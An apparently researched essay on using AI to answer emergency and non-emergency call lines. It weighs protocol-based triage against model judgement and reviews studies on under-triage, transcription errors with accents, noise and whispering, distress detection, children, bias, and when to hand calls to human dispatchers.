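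These percentages are a poor guide to safety because wrongly closing an emergency call would raise an AI's percentage. None of these centres has published the share of closed calls that should have reached a person. They could estimate that share by having staff listen to a random sample of closed calls, preferably before each expansion of the AI's use.

The number of such lines keeps growing. According to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*, Salt Lake County's centre planned to launch an AI on 4 December 2026 to answer routine non-emergency calls, while trained dispatchers would still answer 911.

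### Should an AI ever answer an emergency line?

April Heinze of NENA told the Independent Tribune that people reporting an emergency should hear a human voice that is reassuring, competent and empathetic. Fasold, who has used AI on a 911 line for longer than almost anyone, agrees that it should not handle real emergencies. He told Axios that an error on 311, the city's information line, is an inconvenience, but someone could die from an error on 911. The British government does not currently support police use of AI to answer 999 calls.

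The case for AI is strongest where callers are not reaching a human. In Columbia, South Carolina, nearly 23% of 911 calls in 2025 ended before an operator answered, according to GovTech's *23% of 911 Calls in 2025 Went Unanswered in Columbia, S.C* (2026). Those callers waited 24 seconds on average before hanging up. One family called at least 10 times for a man whose blood sugar was dangerously high.

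Some of the 84,400 abandoned calls were pocket dials or repeat reports. In about 76% of the abandoned calls, the centre rang back or the caller got through within an hour, which leaves about 20,000 where neither happened. For any real emergencies among those, a competent AI would have been better than no answer.

Columbia should probably start by using AI for non-emergency calls, which the centre is considering. Nearly 60% of its calls are non-emergencies, and the operators who answer them also answer 911 calls. Even in one of the quietest months, about 22% of 911 calls went unanswered and more than a fifth of posts were vacant, so a filter for sudden surges would not be enough.

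The two positions could be reconciled if an AI picked up when nobody else had and moved likely emergencies up the queue, while every caller kept waiting for a person. Heinze herself describes a limited version, in which a computer temporarily answers every 911 call from the area of a major crash or wildfire and asks whether the caller has a different emergency. But some callers will hang up on a machine, and a city may feel less pressure to fill vacant posts once every call gets some kind of answer.

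On this evidence, an AI should answer an emergency line only when no call-taker is free, and should close only repeat reports of an incident responders already know about. Anyone who hangs up before speaking to a person should get a call or a text back, even if they said "yes".

### Suicide, violence and children

Calls about suicide, violence and children fail most of the tests. Missing an emergency can be fatal, and the caller may be unable or unwilling to say what is wrong, so the AI can't rely on the stated reason for the call.

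TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* reports that, after the New Orleans headline, one commenter wondered what an AI would do with a caller who pretends to order a pizza to be discreet. The city's filter handles this case well, because the caller hasn't said "yes" and so goes to a human. A system that sorts calls by topic could easily get it wrong. The British one is meant to screen out nuisance calls, and Baldock's examples of past nuisance calls to the police include complaints about late pizza deliveries. A caller with a violent partner in the room could sound much like someone making one of those complaints.

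Call centres often learn of a suicide risk from a friend who hasn't heard from someone since a worrying message. The friend may sound calm and ask for a welfare check. An AI could take down the name and address, but a person should hear the call before it ends and decide how quickly to send someone. On a line like Charleston's, this would mean removing welfare checks from the list of calls the AI may close.

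Children may not know which number they have called, and a frightened child may say "yes" to anything an adult voice asks. Many of their calls will be accidents. Charleston City Paper's *When, how to call 9-1-1* (2026) advises parents to hide the phone app before handing a child their phone. Call-takers will therefore get many false alarms if every child is sent to them, but each one takes only a short conversation.

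A centre should apply these exclusions to the caller's words and situation, however the AI has classified the call. If a caller mentions self-harm, a weapon or fear of another person, the AI should transfer the call to a human, even if it began as a question about a parking ticket.

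## Questioning the caller: following a protocol or using the model's own judgement

An AI that takes an emergency call has to find out what is wrong and how urgent it is. One design lets a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, question the caller and decide the urgency itself. In the other, the model only answers a protocol's questions, such as whether the patient is vomiting blood, and a fixed rule turns the answers into an outcome. The fixed rule makes the AI's handling of calls easier to audit, as a script does for human call-takers.

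### How ALLMTS follows a guideline

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, describe a detailed example of the fixed-rule design, built for nurse advice lines. It works from the note that a nurse types during a call. One of their test notes describes a 59-year-old woman whose left arm suddenly went weak half an hour ago, so that she dropped a pan. Her arm recovered within five minutes. ALLMTS handles such a note in four steps:

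1. The model extracts the patient's age and sex, if the note states them, and the main reason for the call. This is normally the chief complaint, unless the note contains something clearly more urgent.
2. A text search narrows 314 adult guidelines to the 50 with the closest titles, and the model picks one. A guideline for a life-threatening condition takes precedence over others that fit.
3. Each guideline has a list of yes-or-no questions for every urgency level, from calling 911 down to care at home. The model answers all of them. Some have several parts, such as vomiting *and* blood in the vomit, and ordinary code combines those parts.
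4. A fixed rule takes the first "yes" at the highest urgency level. For this woman, the correct outcome is to go to an emergency department now.

Some "yes" answers lead to a more suitable guideline instead, and ALLMTS then repeats the last two steps with that guideline. The model never chooses the urgency level.

### How much the guideline helps

Janiszewski and colleagues tested ALLMTS on 566 synthetic scenarios and compared it with the same model, GPT-5.2, working without guidelines.

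| Measure | ALLMTS | Unaided model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 95% | 47% |
| Over-triage, share of all scenarios | 2% | 44% |
| Under-triage, share of all scenarios | 4% | 10% |

Most of the improvement came from the guideline's text. When the model had the chosen guideline in its prompt and picked the outcome itself, it was right 90% of the time. Answering every question and applying the fixed rule added another five percentage points.

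The comparison is somewhat unfair to the unaided model, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the guideline. The model had to choose between 14 outcomes, some of which differ only in whether the patient should phone a doctor or see one. When it only had to choose between five levels of urgency, its accuracy rose to 67%. Some of the remaining errors may also be reasonable clinical judgements that differ from the guideline.

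The test was also circular, as Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge. The company that owns the guidelines wrote the scenarios, each to test one question in one guideline, and the researchers' firm develops the software with that company. On two sets of cases from other sources, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts thought those cases gave too little information to decide without asking the patient further questions.

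A caller's first sentences usually lack detail in the same way. In the main test, the notes already contained the facts that decided the outcome. The 95% result is good evidence that a model can apply a guideline to known facts, but not that it can get those facts from a frightened caller.

### When nobody has asked the question

ALLMTS treats anything missing from the note as false. This is fairly reasonable for a finished note, since a nurse who heard about a serious symptom would normally write it down. It is unsafe in a live call, where a symptom may be missing only because nobody has asked about it. If a caller has said only "my mother's fallen", the system would record that she hasn't hit her head, isn't bleeding and didn't faint. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing an interactive version with an "unknown" answer that leads to another question or to a nurse.

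*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compared two ways of handling missing findings in 1,200 synthetic emergency patients, using six standard medical calculators, including one for chest pain. A model recorded each finding as present, absent or unknown, and code checked whether the unknowns could change the result. The system under-triaged 8.5% of patients when it treated missing findings as normal, compared with 0.1% when it kept them as unknown and asked.

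The 8.5% depends on how many cases lack a decisive fact. Vera Zúñiga set that share at half, but half seems realistic, since only 52% of 584 real case reports contained enough information to settle the category.

The same method works with a rule that uses the first "yes" answer. Suppose a man rings and says, "Mum's slipped in the kitchen and can't put any weight on her ankle. She's sitting here telling me not to bother you." The protocol below is invented.

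| Question, most urgent first | Outcome if yes | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Is she hard to wake or struggling to breathe? | Ambulance with sirens | No |
| Did she hit her head, and does she take blood thinners? | Ambulance without sirens | Unknown |
| Is she unable to put weight on the leg? | Clinic today | Yes |
| Is the ankle swollen? | Advice on care at home | Unknown |

A system that counts "unknown" as "no" sends her to a clinic. If the AI instead treats "unknown" as a third answer, it can tell that the question about her head and blood thinners could still change the outcome, so it asks. It doesn't need to ask about swelling, because it already has a "yes" at a more urgent level.

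If the son says she takes no blood thinners, the answer to the whole question is "no" whether or not she hit her head, and she can go to the clinic. If she does take them and neither she nor the son knows whether she hit her head, the answer is still unknown. The AI should then choose the more urgent outcome or pass the call to a person.

Asking only questions whose answers could change the result also saves time. In Vera Zúñiga's test, this policy was as accurate as asking about every missing fact and needed about half as many questions (0.92 per case instead of 1.78).

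Choosing the more urgent outcome when information is missing can lead to over-triage. Vera Zúñiga's system over-triaged roughly one patient in ten when a simulated clinician sometimes couldn't answer or answered wrongly. Finland's rule of always sending an urgent response when the caller is not with the patient has the same drawback. An ambulance with sirens is justified when nobody can say whether the patient is breathing. For most other unknowns, it takes fewer resources to let a call-taker try to get the answer.

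### Telling a "no" from a "not sure"

Having three possible answers helps only if the AI sorts the caller's replies correctly. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a text chatbot built around 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The chatbot moves to the next question only after a clear yes or no. If the reply is uncertain, it asks the user to confirm, and if the reply is off-topic, it repeats the question.

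Liu and colleagues' system handled 99.1% of 37,200 synthetic replies acceptably. But an error rate of 0.9% per question gives about a 9% chance of at least one error in a ten-question call, if the errors are independent. The system did worst on short replies, misreading 1.9% of them and moving on. It did this with only 0.3% of vague replies, probably because it usually stopped to check them. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

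Checking uncertain replies takes time, however. The chatbot classed about three-quarters of the vague replies as uncertain, including many it had understood correctly. MPDS call-takers should normally take "No, I don't think so" as a no. An AI on an emergency line could do the same for minor questions and confirm only the answers that would lower the call's urgency a lot.

Without such a rule, models tend to err the other way. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a test of simulated consultations, they often responded superficially to unclear answers instead of following up.

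A centre can also check separately that the AI asked the required questions. *LogiDebrief* (2025) describes software for reviewing human call-takers. The software expresses 911 rules in formal logic and uses a language model to look for each step in the transcript. One rule is that call-takers should check whether the patient is breathing normally in any medical emergency. If the same check ran during an AI's call, it could stop the AI from recording "no" as the answer to a question it never asked.

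### How unaided models judge urgency

Tests of models that use their own judgement have produced very different rates of missed emergencies. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported the most alarming rate in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative had played down the symptoms. The tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of cases that needed no medical care.

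The 52% figure represents 33 of 64 responses to only four cases, which covered an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. The tool missed no emergencies in another 128 responses about textbook cases such as stroke.

The researchers also told the tool to choose one of four letters and not to ask clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four emergencies. Under-triage was 17% with the original instructions. With messages written as a patient would write them, it was 50% when the models replied in their own words and 21% when they had to answer with one letter.

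Every free-text "miss" advised the patient to see a doctor within a day or two, and many added that the patient should go to hospital if, say, a blood sugar reading was high. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free-text answers made escalation depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. A test that stops after one message can't score that behaviour fairly. But a phone AI that gives such advice has to stay on the line until the caller reports the reading, because a caller who hangs up may never take it.

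Results for psychiatric emergencies are more encouraging. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each chatbot on 112 cases written for the study at four levels of urgency, for 1,680 trials. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In 97.1% of their 786 errors across all urgency levels, they recommended more urgent care than the case needed.

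Accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8% across chatbots and was only 19.6% for cases that needed an assessment within a week. Clinicians also agreed less about the middle levels, so some of those errors are debatable. The chatbots mostly ranked the cases in a sensible order but set the boundaries between levels too low. A centre could correct much of this by moving the thresholds, which it would also do to reflect its own ratio of misses to false alarms.

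The 5.5% is probably still optimistic for phone calls. Each chatbot got one message containing every relevant fact, with a median length of 564 words. A message that long would take nearly four minutes to read aloud at a normal pace, and few callers in a crisis would cover everything a psychiatrist wants to know.

### Why questioning is harder than reading

Models do much worse when the facts arrive gradually. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six models agreed with the correct urgency level, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Given a complete hospital record, the best model scored 0.70. The models then read 50 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient in stages, choosing at each stage whether to commit to a level or wait. The best model scored 0.295, while three clinicians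 scored between 0.887 and 0.943.

Most models committed to an answer a quarter or half of the way through the conversation, whereas the clinicians usually waited for later parts. The models' answers depended mainly on the opening exchange about the chief complaint, and deleting later exchanges made almost no difference. Extended reasoning helped only one of the six models, and only slightly.

But when Srirag and colleagues asked two models to find warning signs in the later exchanges, both found them consistently. The weakness seems to be in combining the facts, which a fixed rule would do instead of the model. This is probably the best argument for the protocol design.

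Other tests had similar results. Agents in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reliably escalated clear emergencies but often recommended a level of care without asking enough questions first. The main error in *CARE-Bench* (2026) was giving non-urgent advice before there was enough information to justify it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) found that, in 1,000 simulated headache consultations, models were no more cautious when the patient's history was less detailed.

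Telling a model to ask more questions may not solve this. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MediQ, in which that instruction made diagnoses less accurate.

Newer models may need less help. Vera Zúñiga also let Claude Opus 5.5 run the whole process, including choosing the questions. With a reliable clinician answering its questions, the model was right in 99.6% of cases and answered too early in 0.2%. With an unreliable clinician, it answered too early in 2.7%. However, it had each calculator and a list of the facts that calculator needed, so it was closer to following a protocol than to using its own judgement.

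A fixed rule can miss emergencies too. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the rule-based NHS 111 online checker sent four of five emergencies to hospital but recommended a call with a nurse for the fifth, a sudden form of glaucoma. ChatGPT and Gemini caught all five, but both rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was. Five cases are too few to show which approach is safer, but a centre should test its protocol as well as the model that follows it.

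### Bias in ambiguous police calls

Police calls often leave more room for judgement, and an unaided model may rely on assumptions about the people involved. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, using 15 pairs of invented 911 transcripts. The transcripts in each pair differed in only one detail. For example, the caller in one version described the suspect as a Black man, or mentioned signs that the person was Muslim, and the caller in the other did not. In the gender pairs, one version had a woman and the other a man. Eleven models assigned each transcript one of five police priority levels, 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 outputs.

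In six pairs about violence in progress, such as a stabbing, the detail changed the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. In the other nine pairs, which included loitering and an abandoned bag, the average change was 0.207 levels, equivalent to moving about one call in five by one level.

Signs that a man was Muslim raised the average priority when he had left a bag in a subway station but lowered it when he was standing near a monument. In English, a report of being followed home got a lower priority on average when the caller described the follower as Black. The effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the effect of race was about half as large. A centre that takes calls in several languages therefore can't rely on an audit in only one of them.

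Guey and colleagues did not try to establish which priority was correct, so the audit shows inconsistency rather than error. It also has only five pairs for each kind of detail. Even so, loitering and suspicious behaviour are typical of the calls an AI would get on a non-emergency line, so good results on stabbings are weak evidence of how it would perform there.

The models in this audit had definitions of the priority levels but no questions to work through. Specific questions, such as whether the man has threatened anyone, might leave less room for bias. This is untested, and a model could still answer a vague question differently for different people. A buyer should run paired calls through the complete system, including the protocol.

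### When no protocol fits

In 9 of the 566 scenarios (1.6%), ALLMTS answered "no" to every question and so produced no outcome. The share would probably be much higher in live calls, because every scenario was written to match a guideline. In one of the two outside sets, more than half of ALLMTS's errors were missing answers. Human call-takers face this problem constantly, as Vaud's many "undefined problem" missions show.

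Sometimes a suitable protocol exists but the AI picks the wrong one. Liu and colleagues' chatbot chose the right flowchart 85% of the time. A common cause of its mistakes was patients mentioning related symptoms together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. A simple text search put the right flowchart among its top three 95% of the time. It would be safer to ask the most urgent questions from all three flowcharts before choosing one.

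If nothing fits, that chatbot tells the user to seek medical care. People who ring an emergency centre are already doing that, so the AI should pass them to a call-taker instead. It should never treat the lack of a match as a sign that the problem is minor.

The model's own judgement is useful because it can catch emergencies that the protocol misses. Suppose a woman rings about a headache and mentions that her husband and children have headaches too. If the headache protocol asks only about the patient, it may recommend rest and painkillers, while a model could recognise possible carbon monoxide poisoning. A centre could let the model's estimate raise the urgency assigned by the protocol but never lower it.

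Because unaided models over-triage so much, the centre should normally bring in a call-taker, rather than send an ambulance, when the model rates a call as more urgent than the protocol does. It shouldn't wait for the model to report low confidence, because the chatbots Weilnhammer and colleagues tested reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. A disagreement between the protocol and the model is a more promising trigger, and repeated disagreements on the same complaint would suggest that the protocol lacks a question.

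## Hearing distress, accents, noise and silence

A protocol only works if the AI understands the caller's answers correctly. On the phone it has to rely on sound, and callers may have a strong accent, be standing beside a motorway or be unable to speak safely. A caller's tone can also contradict their words, as when someone in tears insists that nothing is wrong.

### Two ways to process a voice

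In a cascaded voice system, a speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, a language model reads the text and writes a reply, and a third program speaks it. The text is easy to log and to match with a protocol's questions. But if a woman says "I'm fine" through tears, the model receives only the words, so it can't take her crying into account.

A realtime voice system takes in sound and produces speech directly, so it has access to the sound of a caller crying when it decides what to do, but it might not use that information.

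### Four voice systems and a crying caller

In June 2026, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou tested four commercially available realtime systems in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*: GPT Realtime 2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live from Google, and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash from Alibaba. Each system played a 911 dispatcher calling back a number that had just disconnected. The caller kept insisting that the first call had been an accident and everything was fine, speaking calmly in one version and crying throughout in the other.

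All four systems ended the call with the crying caller in all five runs, just as they did with the calm one. Under the NENA standard the researchers cite, a dispatcher should have sent someone to check that the caller was safe.

Most of the systems could detect the distress. When the researchers played them the caller's opening words and asked if the speaker sounded distressed, three of the four reliably answered yes for the crying version and did so less often for the calm one. Omni Plus got all 40 answers right. Omni Flash answered yes for the crying clip every time, but also for the calm clip in 15 of 20 attempts. A text-only model given only the words never called the speaker distressed, so the other systems' answers must have come from the voice.

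The researchers also tried two instructions. One told the system to pay close attention to how the caller sounded. The stricter one added that it must not act on the words alone if the tone suggested danger or pressure. They tested the same instructions in a second scenario, where a bank's fraud agent calls a customer to confirm a transfer of $8,400. The table combines the results from the four systems.

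| Instruction | Crying 911 caller: call kept open | Frightened bank customer: transfer not approved | Calm bank customer: transfer not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Attend to the voice | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Also, don't act on words alone | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The stricter instruction helped a lot at the bank but hardly at all on the 911 callback, where only one run of Omni Plus kept the line open. With the instructions, the systems mentioned the caller's distress aloud more often but still ended the call. The prompt may partly explain this, because it described the call as a "short, routine callback" and left out that the dispatcher could send someone.

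The test is also limited by its use of generated speech, although five human listeners all recognised the intended emotion in the emotional clips. Five runs per system on each prompt are also very few. A system that hung up on 80% of crying callers would hang up in all five runs about a third of the time. But across all three prompts, the four systems ended 59 of 60 calls with the crying caller, so the overall failure is unlikely to be due to chance.

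One possible fix is to ask the model separately, during the call, whether the caller sounds distressed, and have ordinary code keep the line open if the answer is yes. Bartelds and colleagues did not test this. It might work with Omni Plus, but with Omni Flash it would raise false alarms for most calm callers. Staff who check the AI's work would also have to listen to recordings, because transcripts of these calls look normal.

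### How one wrong word sends help to the wrong place

In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) had 78 people in the US say the names of 29 San Francisco streets. Fifteen speech recognisers from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft got 44% of the names wrong on average. In one error, a recogniser wrote "Bont" for "Font", meaning Font Boulevard. An error like that in an emergency call may leave the ambulance with no usable address.

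Word error rate, the usual accuracy measure, can understate this problem. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said. The largest Whisper model, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, had a word error rate of 14% on these recordings but got 27% of the street names wrong. Word error rate can also overstate the problem. In *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a test of banking assistants with British speakers, one recogniser had a word error rate of nearly 50% in noise, but the assistant still handled 67% of requests correctly because most of the errors were filler words.

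To check an address, it would be safer for an AI to ask for a cross street or landmark and compare the answer with the phone's location than to read the address back. "Bont" and "Font" sound so similar on the phone that the caller may well say yes to the wrong one. When Zhou and colleagues gave several models all 29 street names in advance, average accuracy was still only 76%, and a real city has far more streets to confuse. Training a small model on fewer than 1,000 synthetic recordings of the names worked better, and improved accuracy by roughly 60% or more for people whose primary language was not English.

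A misheard word can change a symptom. If a caller says "He isn't breathing properly" and the speech recogniser writes "He is breathing properly" (an invented example), the error reverses the answer to one of the protocol's most important questions. A system that follows fixed rules will then act on the wrong answer. The AI should confirm such an answer by asking what the caller can see, rather than by repeating the question.

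Transcription errors are easier to catch when they make no sense. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, "How much have I spent at Tesco" was transcribed as "Hi Monte Santesco", so the assistant did nothing and the customer could try again. On an emergency line, a plausible error is more dangerous because nothing prompts the AI to ask the caller to repeat what they said.

### Who gets misheard

These errors affect some callers more than others. Zhou and colleagues found that the recognisers got 64% of street names right for people whose only primary language was English, and 46% for people whose primary language was not English. They then looked up a small Whisper model's transcriptions on a map. The resulting locations were on average 1.26 miles from the right street for the first group and 2.4 miles for the second, excluding the 9% of recordings for which the search returned no location.

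Regional accents also cause transcription errors. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) tested a recent open-source recogniser on 13 men with non-standard British accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most of the wrong words sounded like what the speaker had said, and most changed the meaning. *TRIDENT* (2025), which proposes a system for Caribbean emergency calls, cites a word error rate of 89% for Jamaican Patois, compared with typically below 5% for standard English. Extra training on broadcast speech reduced the Patois rate to 30%, but a frightened caller is likely to speak in a stronger dialect than a newsreader.

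Age and illness can also make speech harder to transcribe, and older or ill callers may be the most likely to need an ambulance. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026), Whisper models had word error rates of 8.6% to 10.1% on older people's spontaneous speech and tended to drop hesitations. A hesitant "no… um… no" could then look like a firm one, so the AI wouldn't check it. In *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025), the best model got about 26% of words wrong when people who had had a stroke named objects, even after training on similar speech. *WhisperD* (2025) reports that Whisper produced no text for some people with dementia who spoke quietly, and invented text when it couldn't recognize what others said.

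Speech recognition has particular trouble with very short answers. In the stroke study, one Whisper model had a word error rate of 91% on single words from healthy speakers before extra training, compared with about 3% reported in earlier work for continuous speech. A 2026 review, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, cites tests in which Google and Amazon systems got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong over 90% of the time, usually by deleting or distorting them. It also reports higher error rates for Black speakers. An AI that asks mostly yes-or-no questions will get many such answers, so when the transcript is blank it should ask again instead of assuming the caller said nothing.

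Some callers switch languages when they are frightened. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti et al., 2026) tested eleven live transcription systems on recordings that joined a clip in English to one in another language. With only English selected, Google's Gemini, Deepgram and a self-hosted copy of Whisper lost the other language in 86% to 99% of recordings. Selecting both languages cut this to between 33% and 46%. OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe lost it in at most 20% of recordings, even when set to English. An emergency call centre that selects only English could therefore lose half of what a bilingual caller says.

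These gaps add to any bias in how the model judges urgency from the text. They are probably larger on emergency lines, because nearly all of these recordings came from people in no danger.

### Noise

Emergency calls often come from loud places. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (Moser, Stanic and Sariyar, 2025) tested six speech recognisers on 99 synthetic German emergency conversations with four kinds of added background noise. The word error rate was about 6 percentage points higher than in the quietest recordings when the speech was only slightly louder than the noise, and about 20 points higher when the noise was louder than the speech.

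Noise from a crowded station did the most harm. It turned "oxygen mask" into "oxygen mass", which a reader can easily correct, and "intravenous" into "intranasal", which is much harder to spot. Background chatter made little difference in this test. But when Mansoor and colleagues used recordings from a microphone across the room, with several people talking, every system got at least 39% of words wrong. Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips. The microphone's distance probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. A caller who puts the phone down on speaker to start CPR will sound more like the recordings in the second.

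A vendor's assurance that it trained its recogniser on emergency audio is, by itself, weak evidence that the recogniser will perform well. Moser and colleagues got their worst results from a model that its makers had adapted with less than two hours of rescue conversations. Their best results came from a model trained on thousands of hours of ordinary Swiss German and High German speech in many accents.

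### Callers who can't speak freely

Someone hiding from an intruder or sitting next to a violent partner may be able only to whisper or answer yes or no, or may be unable to make any sound. Call-takers learn to treat such a call as a possible emergency. They listen for background sounds, ask yes-or-no questions, and suggest other signals. In the UK, the operator who first answers a 999 call asks a silent caller to cough or tap the keys. If the operator still can't tell whether a mobile caller needs help, the call goes to an automated system called Silent Solution, where the caller can press 55 to reach the police.

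An AI could copy much of this, but it first has to recognise whispered speech. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Zoom's recogniser had a word error rate of 7.4% on normal speech in a quiet room, and GPT-Live-Transcribe had a rate of 7.3%. On whispered speech, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7% and GPT-Live-Transcribe's to 8.8%. Four of the eleven systems left out more than a quarter of the whispered words. That result comes from one speaker and 16 clips, but when 107 people whispered the same passage, the same four systems left out between 7% and 31% of the words, while six others left out less than 2%.

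The cause is sometimes a speech detector, a program that decides whether there is speech to transcribe. When the researchers let one discard audio it classified as silence, Whisper's word error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Two of the other systems cut off the last three or more words of 4 of the 16 clips, with no sign in the text that anything was missing. If a caller whispers "He's in the kitchen and he's got a knife", the AI might receive only "He's in the kitchen".

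Removing the detector may cause the opposite problem. Whisper can add invented text to silent stretches of a recording, according to *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), so a silent call could seem to contain a conversation. But reducing one risk doesn't have to increase the other. When Mansoor and colleagues relaxed the detector in front of one model, missing whispered words fell from 32.2% to 5.7%, and the model still wrote nothing during silence. A sensible design would send all the sound to the recogniser and use the detector only to mark doubtful passages, which the AI could then ask the caller to confirm by pressing a key.

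The AI also needs to accept key presses, taps and long pauses as answers, and it shouldn't hang up just because nobody has spoken for ten seconds. Its questions should let the caller reveal as little as possible, since someone else may be listening to the caller's side. "Do you need the police? Just say yes or no" is safer than "Can you tell me what's happening?" If the phone is on speaker, even that question could put the caller in danger, so the AI should start with a neutral request, such as asking the caller to press any key if they can't talk. Any of these signs should bring a human call-taker onto the line.

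### Children

Children may freeze even when nobody is threatening them. In *Emergency call training in primary school children*, Peters, Bagci and Müller (2026) had 71 German pupils aged 7 to 9 ring a mock emergency line about a playground accident in a photograph. Seven couldn't say anything after the dispatcher's greeting, although they knew the call was a test. Some hung up or began to cry. Of the 64 who spoke, eight couldn't say where the ambulance should go, seven of them from the younger class. A real emergency would presumably be harder, and the school was in a fairly affluent area where most children already knew the emergency number.

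The dispatcher's manner seemed to affect the children's performance a great deal. Two dispatchers used the same script, but their children's results differed significantly on 11 of 13 measures. One dispatcher was patient and playful and praised the children's answers. The other was more formal and left longer pauses, and several children fell silent. The two tested different mixes of children, so their manner may not explain all of the difference.

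An AI has the advantage of being able to use the same gentle tone on every call, but these results don't show how a frightened child would respond to a machine. It should greet the child simply, ask for one thing at a time, and encourage the child during silences. It should also look up the phone's location without waiting for an address, and ask about things the child can see, such as a school or a shop.

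The AI first has to recognise that the caller is a child, and current systems seem to judge this largely from the words. When Bartelds and colleagues played them older adult voices reading lines written for a young child, GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs and Omni Plus did so in 38. The researchers did not test the reverse, but a child who calmly reports that "Grandad has fallen over" could well be mistaken for an adult.

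### Whether emotion predicts severity

A caller's distress is weak evidence that the case is serious. Bartelds and colleagues cite a 2025 study that linked callers' distress to patients' outcomes, which is consistent with the Taiwanese finding on hysterical callers and cardiac arrest. But a calm voice doesn't reliably mean that nothing is wrong.

*Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* covers 655 cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen in which the caller was with the patient and nobody had started CPR. Researchers listened to the calls and judged only 32.2% of the callers to be emotionally stressed, based on signs such as crying, screaming or not paying attention. An AI that relied on distress to recognise these arrests would have missed about two-thirds of them, even if it had detected distress perfectly.

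The caller's relationship to the patient seems to explain much of the difference. The study's percentages imply that about half of the relatives were stressed, compared with about 3% of the health professionals. An AI that ordered the queue by how upset callers sounded would often put a daughter reporting a cardiac arrest ahead of a nurse reporting one.

Detecting emotion is unreliable too. *TRIDENT* cites research in which software identified emotions correctly 63% of the time in laboratory recordings but only 45.6% in real emergency calls. It also points out that a caller can sound as desperate about lost keys as about a house fire. In *Exploring the challenges to telephone triage in pre-hospital emergency care*, human dispatchers said that shouting and insults distracted them and harmed their decisions. An AI trained on those decisions could learn to treat angry callers worse.

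The safest rule is to let a distressed voice raise the urgency of a call but never let a calm voice lower it. Distress alone should usually lead to another question or a human call-taker rather than an ambulance with sirens. It should count most when it contradicts what the caller says, as it did with the crying caller, because then what was said is the only reason to end the call.

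## When and how to hand the call to a human

A crying caller, an unanswered question and a complaint that fits no protocol are reasons to bring in a call-taker. But every handover takes a call-taker away from someone else, so an AI can't pass on every call it has the slightest doubt about. Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 1970, mostly for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories.

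### When to leave the decision to someone else

Chow set out the basic rule, known as the reject option, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The classifier may decline to decide, but it incurs a fixed penalty when it does. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that the classifier should decline whenever the expected loss from its best answer is higher than that penalty.

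Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of *r*, and the probability of an emergency is *p*. "Emergency" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and "routine" is wrong with probability *p*. Abstaining therefore has the lowest expected loss when *r* < *p* < 1 − *r*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *r* = 0.2, where the classifier decides only if *p* is below 20% or above 80%.

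Closing an emergency call does far more harm than sending an ambulance needlessly. Let *p* be the probability that a call is an emergency, *m* the harm from closing an emergency call, *s* the harm from sending an ambulance needlessly, and *r* the harm from taking up a call-taker's time. The AI should hand over when *r*/*m* < *p* < 1 − *r*/*s*. If *m* is 1,000, *s* is 50 and *r* is 1, it should hand over at any probability between 0.1% and 98%, and so act alone only when it is almost certain either way.

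Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to every handover to a human. Learning to defer is more realistic because it also accounts for the human's mistakes and the wait. Under this approach, the AI hands over the call when its expected loss is greater than the human's expected loss plus the expected loss from waiting.

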